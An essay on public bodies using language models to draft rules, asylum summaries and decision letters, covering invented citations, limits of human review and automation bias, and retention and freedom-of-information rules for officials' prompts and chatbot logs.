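Some governments want language models to draft laws. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. A presentation to staff suggested that the model could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and the department's top lawyer said it wanted rules that were "good enough". The department had already used AI on a draft aviation rule, which was then unpublished.

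Such a regulation would face more scrutiny than the HHS notices did. The department would normally have to publish it as a proposal, accept comments and answer the significant ones, and a court could then apply *State Farm*. But these checks only work if people outside the department have time to use them. If Gemini lets the department propose rules several times as fast, airlines and railways can hire more lawyers, but a small safety charity will have to choose which proposals to read. Dooling's objection to outsourcing the reasons for a rule also applies most strongly here, because a department that leaves most of the writing to Gemini may not learn that a rule is a bad idea until it reads the comments or an accident happens.

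In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, and the Financial Times reported that the government planned to use AI to help write new laws and to review and amend existing ones. The system would link legislation to court rulings and to data on the effects of laws, and would suggest changes. The government expected law-making to become 70% faster, but it made this forecast before the programme had completed any laws.

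Courts in most countries rarely review the evidence behind a statute, so the legislature would have to deal with a false study in a law-making file. In the United Arab Emirates, the Federal National Council is mainly advisory, so the government largely has to check itself. The British Treasury, by contrast, does not draft legislation with AI.

A model can help draft a rule without being trusted to find the evidence for it. It can detect that a bill defines "vehicle" in two ways, and a drafter can confirm this by reading both clauses. But if it writes that a speed limit of 20 miles an hour cuts deaths by 40%, somebody has to find the study, read it and decide whether it applies to the roads in question.

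### Whether a false footnote taints a policy

People who would discard a whole policy over a few invented references are usually less concerned about the references than about how the text was written. Since nobody can have read a study that does not exist, an invented citation means that someone stated a conclusion before finding support for it, and there is no reason to think this happened only in the places that outsiders checked. In South Africa, the department had also asked the public to comment on the basis of evidence that was partly invented.

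Defenders of a policy can answer that its citations are not its only support. Whether South Africa should regulate AI, for example, does not depend on six articles. A government may also favour abstinence teaching for moral reasons, and Cooper said it was entitled to its own view. A statement with a false reference may still be true, and better research may support it.

American courts may uphold an agency's decision despite one bad ground if another ground is sound and the agency would clearly have acted on it alone. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that an appeals judge recently raised a similar question about a court order that had blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes and contained AI hallucinations. The judge asked whether the appeals court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the result.

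The defenders are right about policies that openly rest on values. If HHS had simply announced that it preferred abstinence, voters could have judged that preference, and the footnotes would not have mattered. But HHS wanted money that Congress had reserved for proven programmes, so it needed proof. More generally, a department that justifies a policy with research is telling the public why they should accept it. If the research turns out to be invented, the department should not be able to say that the research never mattered.

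A fair test of a policy that cites invented sources is to remove each false reference and every claim that depends on it, then ask whether the rest would still justify the policy. In the HHS notices, almost nothing would remain to support the body literacy requirement, and the abstinence requirement would have to be judged on other grounds. The ENISA report would still have 466 footnotes, and a correction might be enough if the agency identified each finding that had lost its source.

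The department should have to do this work, since it has the drafts and knows, or should know, why each reference is there. If it cannot identify which proposals relied on the false sources, it has good reason to withdraw the whole text and to state the reason in the withdrawal notice. Malatsi withdrew the whole text but did not state the reason in the notice.

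## What human review must involve

Ministers usually answer worries about invented facts by promising that a person checks the machine's work. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that the department had designed the tool on the "human in the loop" principle, and that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. Such a check is useful only if officials can find the tool's mistakes and are free to act on them.

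### Four conditions

Lord Sales's suggestions about oversight, together with the Australian cases on ministers who had too little time, give four conditions for a meaningful review:

- The reviewer has the source file. Nobody could tell from Kémy Adé's refusal letter alone that she had never built a robot panel.
- The reviewer has time to read it, as the minister in *Carrascalao* did not.
- The reviewer is competent, which means knowing both the law and the mistakes that the tool tends to make. Ontario's course on using AI responsibly, which few staff had taken, is voluntary, according to the Auditor General of Ontario.
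- The reviewer has the authority to depart from the draft and is willing to use it. Nevada's plan to investigate every disagreement with its tool would weaken that willingness.

An official can sign off on a letter without reading it, so sign-off alone is not review. A spot check may be thorough, but it covers only a sample. Suppose a department has issued 10,000 letters, 500 of them wrong, and an expert examines 200. The expert will find about ten bad letters and can estimate the error rate quite well, but about 490 other people will still have a wrong letter. Departments need spot checks to find out whether a tool is any good, but they still have to review each letter.

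### How people treat a machine's draft

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A drafting tool can create the same problem if approving a letter takes one click but correcting it means going back to the file.

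People will even approve text in which a machine has distorted their own opinions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs on political questions and were then given an AI version to edit until it reflected their views. They edited it only 23% of the time, mostly making small changes, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. But about 10,000 readers, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the writers of the AI versions as more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8 points). Most writers said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Warning another group that AI tends to do this had no reliable effect on how often they edited.

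These writers weren't officials, but they knew better than anyone what the text was supposed to say. A visa officer with a mild doubt about a bank statement could just as easily approve a letter that presents the doubt as a firm finding.

Anchoring, the pull of the first version a person sees, is a related problem. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions of writing with AI and interviewed 19 participants. It found that people often turned to the AI's suggestions before working out their own ideas, and then elaborated on those suggestions. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. An officer who starts from a draft refusal may improve its argument about the applicant's savings without considering whether to refuse.

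Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. All four that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice on an identification task 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the general public. Officials are closer to the experts and the cadets, though a caseworker with a daily target has a reason to hurry, like a crowd worker trying to get through as many tasks as possible.

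Medicine has the most evidence on people who check machine-written drafts at work, but the findings conflict. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. By contrast, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors and omissions. The kind of error probably explains part of the gap. A misheard word often looks odd on the page, but a reviewer can notice an omission only by knowing what should have been there. In live pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, doctors used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

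The best experiment with public officials measured their overall performance but not how many errors they caught. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Some answered questions about insurance companies' reports, and those with an AI tool scored 17% higher than those without and took an average of 33 minutes instead of 50. Others analysed a large insurance dataset, and those with AI scored 12% lower and were no faster.

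Even on the documents, the tool helped staff when the answer was in one section, but those who used it did worse when they had to collect information from the whole report. Visa officers often have to collect information from across a file, for example to check whether an applicant's bank statements contradict her employer's reference.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

An asylum interview transcript can run to more than 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on 2024 pilots of two tools, one that summarises transcripts and one that searches the department's information on conditions in asylum seekers' home countries. Officials with the summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript than a comparison group. The search tool saved 37 minutes a case.

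Quality checkers found a similar proportion of decisions sound with and without each tool. But specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so officials in the pilot made their decisions without seeing those summaries. In the evaluation's survey, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but this is weak evidence either way because it represents six of only 26 respondents.

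A saving of 23 minutes, or 32%, implies that officials needed about 72 minutes for a transcript without a summary and 49 with one. This is hard to explain if they must still read all the evidence, because the summary adds to their reading. The Home Office says that the summary worked as a refresher and introduced officials to the basis of the claim, and people read faster when they know what is coming. But officials may also have read less of the transcript. The pilot can't settle this, because its time data came from the officials themselves and it did not report how much they read. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) argues that the tool saves time only if the summary replaces reading. That is too strong, since a summary can also speed up reading, but a third of the reading time is a large saving for an outline to produce in that way.

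The Home Office gave the search tool to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summaries to all caseworkers from April 2026. Its experts then checked 203 summaries between April and July. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed a first assessment, and that 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage also failed. Open Rights Group, the digital rights organisation that investigated the tools, puts the share of sampled summaries unfit for use at 22% or 15%, depending on the stage, and says the procedure for failing a summary is unclear. According to Illingworth, who used replies to freedom of information requests, a summary cannot fail for leaving something out. The share that could mislead an official may therefore be higher.

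The 203 summaries were about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. If they were typical, then even at the lower rate, more than 10,000 summaries in those months were unfit for use. Illingworth found that officials had sent in seven error reports in four months. Some officials must have noticed a mistake, relied on the transcript instead and not reported it. Still, seven is so few that the department cannot assume its officials are catching the errors.

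Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found no quality control for the text that the search tool generates. In April, Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing the tool, but by August another minister had confirmed that the testing had stopped. According to a March 2026 legal opinion reported by Electronic Immigration Network, officials who rely on the summaries may overlook relevant evidence, and no safeguard requires them to check a summary against its source.

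The savings have not yet appeared in the department's output. Since April 2026 it has made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. The tools may not have contributed to either change, since staffing and the mix of claims also affect how fast officials decide.

### Forty drafts a day

In an illustrative case, an officer who reviews 40 drafts in a 7.5-hour day has 11.25 minutes for each. That may be enough for a licence renewal, but it is less than a quarter of the time that Home Office officials spent on a transcript with a summary to help them.

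If 5% of drafts contain a serious error and officers catch 60% of those, 2% of decisions (0.05 × 0.4) would be issued with a serious error, or 2,000 in every 100,000. Catching 90%, about the share caught in the speech-recognition notes, would reduce that to 500. Catching 30%, as the physicians did with planted errors, would raise it to 3,500. The Home Office recorded 160,077 asylum outcomes in 2025, according to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*. Excluding withdrawn claims and administrative outcomes leaves about 135,000, and 2% of those would be 2,700 people.

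A better tool helps less than one might expect, because people are worse at spotting rare errors. At an error rate of 5%, the officer meets two bad drafts a day. At 1%, there are two a week, and the officer's attention may slip until they catch only 20% of them. In that case, 0.8% of decisions go out wrong. This is much better than 2%, but the review now removes only 0.2 percentage points of error, and the department is relying almost entirely on the tool.

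Whether a 2% rate of serious errors is acceptable depends on how often officials make such errors without the tool. If their rate is 4%, the tool halves the number of people harmed, but if it is 1%, the tool doubles it. Departments seldom publish this rate, and without it ministers and campaigners cannot tell whether a tool has made decisions worse.

Unaided people probably make many errors. *Man and machine* (2026) cites studies that found extreme variation between judges in asylum and immigration cases that courts had assigned at random. Suppose one judge grants 20% of such claims and another grants 70%, with equal caseloads. If each claim has a right answer, the two judges together have decided at least a quarter of their cases wrongly, whatever the correct grant rate is.

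*Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the same materials that human judges had received in an earlier experiment, and the model followed precedent more accurately than the judges did. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the comparison with another experiment. It counted any departure from the law as an error, though judges sometimes have good reasons to depart from precedent. Neither study tested officials, who have less discretion than judges and far more files. But a department that compares tools with a perfect official will reject some that would have helped people.

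A comparison of human and machine errors should consider whom they harm as well as how many there are, because two processes that each produce 2,000 wrong decisions can affect very different people. Tired officials make scattered mistakes, while a tool that describes paid maternity leave as an "absence" may do so for most of the women who have taken any.

### Whether review cures the problem

A serious argument for human review is that people and language models tend to fail in different ways, so a decision that both must approve should be wrong less often than a decision by either alone. Suppose the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, an officer working alone is wrong in 4%, and the errors are unrelated. Both will then be wrong in only 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% of cases, or 200 in 100,000.

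The officers in the example above made ten times as many errors because they had read the draft first. Working alone, they would have decided 96% of cases correctly. When given a plausible but wrong draft, they caught 60% of the mistakes. The argument therefore depends on whether officers form their own view, and research on automation bias and anchoring suggests that they often don't.

Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) argues that requiring a person to sign the final decision does not solve the problem, because the tools shape what an official sees before deciding. On this view, the reviewer mainly serves as someone to blame. That is a fair description of an officer who has 11 minutes for a long file and only the summary to work from, but reviewers with a real chance of finding mistakes do find many. A department that relies on human review should be able to state how many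 drafts each officer handles and how often officers change one. If officers almost never change a draft, that would suggest either that the tool is very good or that they have stopped looking, and only an independent check of the same drafts could show which.

### Designs that help the reviewer

The most direct remedy is for the officer to decide provisionally before seeing the machine's draft. The short note of findings that would later prove the officer's reasons also protects against anchoring. At the error rates above, the officer and the tool would disagree in about 9% of cases, or three or four of the 40 each day, and those would get a second look. The final error rate would still exceed 0.2%, because the second look can go wrong and a confusing file may cause both to err. The officer also has to study every file first, so the department saves only writing time.

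Linking each claim to its source makes checking quicker. The Home Office's designers left such references out of the pilot summaries to keep the tool simple, and some officials said this was why they saved little time. With a link, an officer can see within seconds whether the applicant said that she left home in March. But Pesch explains that, because of how language models work, nobody can trace with certainty which part of the input produced a given part of the output. The link can therefore show only whether a passage supports the claim, and it can't reveal what the summary omits.

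To find omissions, the reviewer can list the important facts from the source before reading the summary, then look for each one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this with AI checkers on clinical notes. A model that scored each note as a whole could tell a note with a missing fact from an intact one about 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Checking against a list raised this to 79%. With false alarms limited, even the best method caught only a little over a third of the notes with an omission. People might do better or worse than the AI checkers, but the method is easy to apply. An officer who had listed "four months' leave" and "on full pay" from Ms Osei's employer's letter would have seen at once that the summary contained only the first.

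Researchers have also tried designs that make users stop and think before they accept a draft. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. Only some of the designs differed significantly in how often users accepted the faulty plans and drafts, so a department can't assume that every such design will help.

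Telling reviewers the tool's true error rate may do more than a general warning. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that reviewers who overestimate a tool's reliability check less and miss more errors. In its experiment, the reviewers appear to have been language models. When they believed the error rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they knew the true rate was 30%, they looked something up in all 40.

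The same work gives a rule for when a department could safely stop reviewing a type of letter. If a fraction *q* of letters is wrong, the chance that *n* letters chosen at random are all correct is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*q*. A department that tolerates errors in 1% of letters would therefore need to check about 300 in a row without finding a mistake. The Home Office's sample of 203 summaries contained at least 30 failures.

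Finally, a department can test its reviewers by slipping drafts with known errors into their work and withdrawing any they approve before those drafts are sent. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the results will probably overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. They would still help the department set workloads. For example, they might show that officers catch 80% of planted errors when they review 20 drafts a day but only 30% when they review 40.

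## Which prompts and drafts must be kept, and who can see them

Kémy Adé could prove that her refusal letter described somebody else's job. To find out how that job got into the letter, her lawyer would need the officer's prompt, the documents the officer gave the tool and whatever the tool wrote. Whether he could get them depends first on whether they are public records. If they are, a retention schedule sets how long the public body must keep them, which may be forever or only a few days. If they still exist when he asks for them, an exemption may let the body withhold them.

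The rules on keeping prompts and drafts often differ from the rules on who can see them. In Washington State, an official's prompt can be a public record, and the official can still lawfully delete it the same afternoon. A British department may have to release a prompt that no law required it to keep.

### The American memorandum

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* sets out which prompts and outputs American federal agencies must keep. The acting chief records officer, Fischer (2026), sent it to agencies on 21 August 2026.

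Under the Federal Records Act, information that an agency made or received is a record only if the agency also preserved it, or had good reason to, as evidence of what it did or for the information it contains. The National Archives therefore concludes that using an AI tool does not in itself create a record. An agency has to look at what happened to the material, including whether officials relied on it in a decision, used it for official business, shared it or saved it in an agency system. An agency has not necessarily "received" a conversation that is stored only on the servers of a company such as OpenAI.

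The memorandum gives two examples. In the first, an employee asks a chatbot questions for a white paper and leaves the tool's log switched on in case she wants the answers later. She changes topic and never uses them, so the log is probably not a record. In the second, a security team suspects an employee of misusing equipment and copies the log of that person's AI use for its investigation, which makes the log a record. An agency could therefore hold such a log for every employee but have a duty to keep only the few it has used.

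Even material that counts as a record may not be kept for long. Agencies can destroy a "transitory" record, which they need for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation, as soon as they stop needing it. They can destroy an "intermediary" record, which they used to create a later record, once the later one exists. Suppose an American benefits officer types "Refuse this claim, income too high", edits the resulting letter and posts it. The agency must keep the letter for as long as it would keep one written without AI, because the National Archives treats the use of AI as "secondary". But it could probably delete the prompt and the first draft before the claimant had read the letter.

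The test is also partly circular. Prompts are likely to be records if someone has saved them in an agency system and has shared them or used them for official purposes, so officials can partly control what becomes a record by not saving their prompts. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies which fail to create records of their AI use insulate their decisions from oversight. The National Archives partly answers this objection. It says that material can be a record even if no retention policy covers it, so long as the agency needs it for legal or business reasons, but the agency itself decides whether it does.

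According to one passage, staff who handle requests under the Freedom of Information Act may have to keep the prompts they used to search for documents, because the agency may later have to swear to a court that the search was adequate. By the same reasoning, an agency should keep the prompt that produced a refusal of benefits, because it may have to explain to a court how it reached that decision. The National Archives does not extend the reasoning to such refusals.

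The memorandum covers agencies, and a separate law covers the president's papers. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of the president's own AI use.

### Broader rules in Washington State, Australia and New Zealand

Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) treats prompts and outputs as public records whenever they relate to public business, even if the official used a personal account. Their status does not depend on whether the official relied on the output or saved it.

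Washington's state archivists reject keeping every generative AI record, which they call "a strategy for chaos", and control the volume through retention periods. *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (Washington State Archives, 2024) tells officials to ask what the conversation was about and what it was for. Conversations that used the tool as a sounding board count as brainstorming and have only transitory value, while those used to develop an ordinance or a strategic plan belong with the other records of how that document was developed.

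*The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026), a post on the local government law blog Coates' Canons, takes a similar view of North Carolina's law, under which an official "makes" a prompt and "receives" the output. It also covers records held on another company's servers. In a 2023 case, Charlotte refused to release its councillors' answers to a survey because they existed only on the computers of its consultant, Ernst & Young. The state's Court of Appeals held that the answers were public records because the contract let the city demand the data at any time. An official who can download a chat history is in much the same position.

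Australia's federal guidance falls between the American and Washington rules. In *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, the National Archives of Australia treats AI-generated text as a Commonwealth record but expects agencies to discard most prompts. Agencies should keep a machine's draft if it contributed significantly to an important document or if officials relied on it in making a decision, and they may then need to keep the prompt and inputs too. For the visa letter, this would probably preserve everything that matters. The Archives adds that if an agency cannot keep prompts it needs as evidence, it may have to consider whether to use AI for the task. The burden belongs with the department, because it chooses its drafting tool and can choose one that keeps a log.

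The New South Wales Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* tells public offices to attach information to every AI-generated record, including the name of the software and the prompts or other inputs. Leaving the record in the chat tool is not enough. Officials may still discard minor drafts, but not drafts that show how someone made a decision.

The New Zealand Government considers the case of an adviser who drafts advice with a generative tool and then edits it. The agency may need to keep the final version, the machine's draft if it meaningfully influenced the result, and the prompt if nobody could otherwise understand how the text was produced. It may also need a record that staff reviewed and approved the text. That record would help an applicant, who could then ask a department that promises human review to prove that the review took place.

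### How much is worth keeping

One argument for narrow record-keeping duties is the volume of prompts. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* quotes an official's figure of more than 3.4 million AI users across the American government in May 2026. If each user typed ten prompts per working day, agencies would accumulate 34 million a day. The text would take up little storage space, but staff would have to sort it. At 30 seconds a prompt, deciding what to keep would occupy about 35,000 people full-time.

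Officials also need a private place to ask basic questions and test weak ideas. A policy adviser should be able to ask a chatbot whether a tax on second homes would work, or what a word in her minister's speech means, without expecting to read the question in a newspaper. If every such question became a permanent record, some officials would stop asking, and others would ask on their own phones. Washington's rule covers personal accounts, but an agency cannot search an account it does not know about.

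The case for wide duties to keep and disclose prompts and drafts is that a prompt may be the only record of what an official wanted. Coates' Canons describes a Washington city employee who used ChatGPT while preparing a call for bids on billing software. The employee asked for requirements that would "exclude" one named vendor "without explicitly saying so", and then for others that would favour a competitor. Some of the wording went into the published call for bids, and the favoured vendor won a five-year contract worth $2.7 million. The losing vendor could have read the requirements and found nothing worse than an odd preference. The bias was explicit only in the prompts, which a reporter obtained through a public records request.

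Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) takes its title from an instruction that the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, gave ChatGPT after the city passed a data centre ordinance without a public hearing. The publication Transformer obtained the chat logs, which also showed that ChatGPT had written most of the ordinance. Before chatbots, an official might have made such a request to a colleague in person, leaving no record. Chatbot logs give the public evidence it has seldom had, but only for as long as somebody keeps them.

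These are cases of carelessness, and an official who has read about them and intends to rig a tender will use a private account. Still, the argument about volume applies mainly to brainstorming. It is weak for text that decides somebody's case or reaches a minister, because a department already keeps a file on each of those and could add one page to it. The best rule would have the tool automatically save the prompt, the list of documents and the first draft to that file, and keep them at least until the time for a challenge has run out. Officials should not choose which prompts survive, since those in Robodebt left the most damaging legal opinion in draft.

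A test that depends on reliance has a related weakness, because the evidence of reliance usually comes from the official. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026) describes a log in which a state employee asked ChatGPT to summarise an article on zoning and explain its proposal. Pennsylvania's housing plan later used similar language. The governor's administration said the summary "did not meaningfully influence" the plan. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is right, because housing advocates commonly make the same proposals.

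### Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said in a January 2025 interview that he often used ChatGPT. On 14 January someone asked his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), for the whole history of his account.

The department refused the request because, according to DSIT's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), the account mixed personal and official conversations, and only the official ones were "held" for the department and so covered by a request. It said that converting the exported data into readable form and separating the two would cost too much. The department suggested a narrower wording that it could answer, for prompts and responses made in Kyle's capacity as secretary of state. It received a request in exactly those words the same day and released the material on 11 March, a month later.

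DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions and ChatGPT's answers. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which of them had the most listeners. He also asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, what digital inclusion meant (twice), and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics. In The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*, a government spokesperson said that his use of the technology did not replace the comprehensive advice he received from officials.

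The seven questions matter because of the precedent their release sets. None of them is shameful, and the one about small businesses is a sensible thing for a technology secretary to ask. According to Willison (2025), in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*, New Scientist, which obtained the questions, believed this was the first test anywhere of whether freedom of information laws cover chatbot conversations. Earlier attempts to get ministers' search histories had failed. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that a search was held not to produce new information, whereas a chatbot writes an answer. That distinction will be hard to maintain now that search engines write answers too.

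The release also shows the limits of a log as evidence. The log has no dates, so a reader cannot tell whether Kyle asked about small businesses before or after he settled a policy on them, and it does not show what he did with the answer. The department itself decided which conversations were official. It counted seven, which is few for a minister who said he used the tool often, but nobody outside the department could check that number.

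Later requesters were less successful. One asked for the prompts that four other DSIT ministers had given to ChatGPT and other generative AI systems in their official roles. In April, DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held information covered by the request, but refused to release it, calling the request vexatious because of the work involved. DSIT advised the requester to narrow "the first component" of the request, about an email with a specific subject line. The requester had not mentioned any email, so someone had evidently copied the paragraph from another refusal. In another reply dated the same day, DSIT (2025) said that the department's other ministers had not used ChatGPT officially. The two replies are consistent only if the material in the first came from other AI tools or was not ministers' prompts.

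DSIT refused a request for the chatbot records of all UK ministers because of the cost (*Records of interactions with ChatGPT*, 2025). It also refused a request for its own staff's logs. Both requests were much broader than the one that succeeded, and a narrow request about a single named minister might still work.

### The Information Commissioner's guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's Freedom of Information Act, confirmed the principle a year later. It announced its guidance on 6 May 2026 in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests*. Most of the guidance deals with members of the public using chatbots to write long requests that sometimes cite non-existent law.

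The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* advises that when staff use AI for work, the FOI Act covers both the prompts and the output. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search it when a request covers them. The authority should also move official material from the tool into its own records system. It cannot withhold an AI-generated text just because the text contains errors, such as an invented job description, though it should explain any doubts about accuracy.

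But the Act covers only information that a body holds, and UK law does little to make departments keep prompts. Thousands of civil servants have used Redbox, the government's own chat tool. DSIT's *Redbox* makes each user responsible for their prompts and for checking the answers. In April 2025, however, departments said they did not keep records of the prompts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). Jon Baines, a data protection specialist at the firm, found this surprising. He thought it could be very important to keep records that had informed policy, though he noted that courts have ruled that public bodies need not keep records before the archiving stage. The High Court read the Public Records Act that way in 2022, when campaigners challenged ministers' use of self-deleting WhatsApp messages.

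It is a criminal offence to delete information after someone has requested it in order to prevent its release, but it is generally not an offence to delete it beforehand. A citizen's right to see a prompt can therefore depend on whether a supplier's software saves conversations by default. A requester who is told that nothing exists also has little basis for challenging that answer. When someone asked the Home Office for information about the use of ChatGPT, it said it held none, and in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025) the ICO accepted this on the balance of probabilities.

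### Cost, burden and policy advice

Section 12 of the UK Act lets a central government department refuse a request if finding and extracting the information would cost more than £600. The regulations value staff time at £25 an hour, so the limit is 24 hours of work. Suppose a minister's account mixes official and personal chats, and an official needs one minute to classify each conversation. The department can check 1,440 conversations within the limit, and a minister who starts ten a day would reach that number in 144 working days, or about seven months. After that, the department could refuse a request for the whole history, and the requester would have to guess at a narrower subject or period.

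The time an official spends blacking out sensitive passages does not count towards the £600 limit, so when this would take too long, departments use section 14, on vexatious requests. Even a serious request can be vexatious if answering it would impose a "grossly oppressive" burden. In its reply about the four ministers, DSIT relied on the ICO's three conditions: the volume is substantial, the department has real concerns that some of the material is exempt, and it cannot easily isolate that material because it is scattered throughout. The public interest in the subject still counts, but only as something to weigh against the work.

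Chat logs easily meet these conditions, since one afternoon's log might contain a personnel problem, a draft speech and a question about antimatter. A department could find and separate the material in minutes if it filed each prompt with the document it produced. Leaving everything in a mixed log gives it a better excuse to refuse a request. The ICO should count poor filing against a department that claims an oppressive burden, because otherwise departments would benefit from filing poorly.

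Policy advice falls under a separate exemption, section 35, which covers the formulation and development of government policy. Unlike the cost limit, this exemption is subject to a public interest test, so the department must release the material unless the case for withholding it is stronger. Civil servants need to be able to tell ministers that an idea is bad, and they may hesitate if their advice will soon appear in the press. That concern also justifies protecting an official's half-formed question to a chatbot, but it is a poor reason to protect the answer, because disclosure will not make a language model's later answers less candid.

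A department may also change its reason for refusing a request. In *HM Treasury* (2026), the ICO considered a request for the contents of Lord Morse's mailbox during his review of the loan charge, a tax on certain pay schemes. The Treasury first cited the policy exemption and asked for more time to weigh the public interest, then refused the request as vexatious because of the burden of answering it. The ICO agreed about the burden but upheld complaints about the refusal notice. A requester who had prepared to argue the public interest in tax policy would have had to argue about the number of emails instead.

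Other exemptions apply to individual decisions. In the *Elsbury* case, a tax adviser asked whether HMRC, the UK tax authority, used language models to check claims for research tax relief. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) reports that HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it to protect tax collection, then argued that it should have neither confirmed nor denied holding any. The tribunal ordered it to answer. If HMRC had won, people who suspected that a machine had written their tax letters could not even have found out whether there were any records to request.

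American officials rely on similar protections. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), by the media lawyer Steve Zansberg, reports that the federal housing department refused to release prompts it had used in making policy, citing the privilege for internal deliberation. Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's AI chats on similar grounds, but the Texas transportation department released many of its employees' ChatGPT conversations. By September 2026, Zansberg had found no published court decision that applied federal or state disclosure laws to officials' AI chats.

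In February 2026, Pennsylvania's open records agency, which is not a court, largely sided with the governor's office, which had argued that the chats were personal working papers and internal deliberation that preceded a decision. State policy allows staff to use generative AI only for drafts that a person then reviews. WPSU points out that if every prompt leads only to a draft, and drafts are exempt from disclosure, then most prompts are exempt. Human review, which is supposed to protect the public, then becomes a reason to withhold the material reviewed.

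Winning the argument can also take too long to be useful. In *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Adam Marshall writes that the backlog of federal FOIA requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that a simple request to the Education Department took 171 days on average. Unless the agency put a hold on an intermediary record, the record could disappear long before anyone opened the request.

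### Prompts as evidence in court

In England, a judge can order a department to hand over its prompts to someone challenging a decision, but this is unusual because judicial review relies on the department's duty of candour. The House of Lords relaxed this practice slightly in *Tweed v Parades Commission* (2006), a Northern Irish case about the route of a march. Lord Bingham said that an authority relying on a significant document should ordinarily produce the document itself, because even a careful summary may distort it. If an officer based a decision on a machine's summary, that reasoning supports disclosing both the summary and the source.

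The prompt would be most useful if it shows that the officer had decided before reading the file, or that the tool supplied the reasons. A prompt such as "Refuse, find grounds" is good evidence of both. A department that must explain how it reached the decision, under its duty of candour, could hardly leave out such a prompt. But English judges will not let an applicant search through papers in the hope of finding a fault, so she needs some reason to think that a tool was involved. A disclaimer like the one on Adé's letter would help, as would a sentence about robot panels.

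People challenging decisions in the United States may see less of this material. A court reviewing a federal agency's decision normally looks only at the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided. In *Oceana v Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington held that documents showing an agency's internal deliberations are not part of that record. Judges make exceptions when there is strong evidence of bad faith. Agencies will probably describe prompts and drafts as deliberation, but a machine's summary that the official relied on looks more like evidence that was before the agency.

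In the Canadian case *Mehrara*, the judge rejected a complaint about missing Chinook output, seeing too little connection between that output and the officer's mistake. If courts extend this approach to language models, an applicant will have to show that the missing prompt mattered, which is difficult without the prompt.

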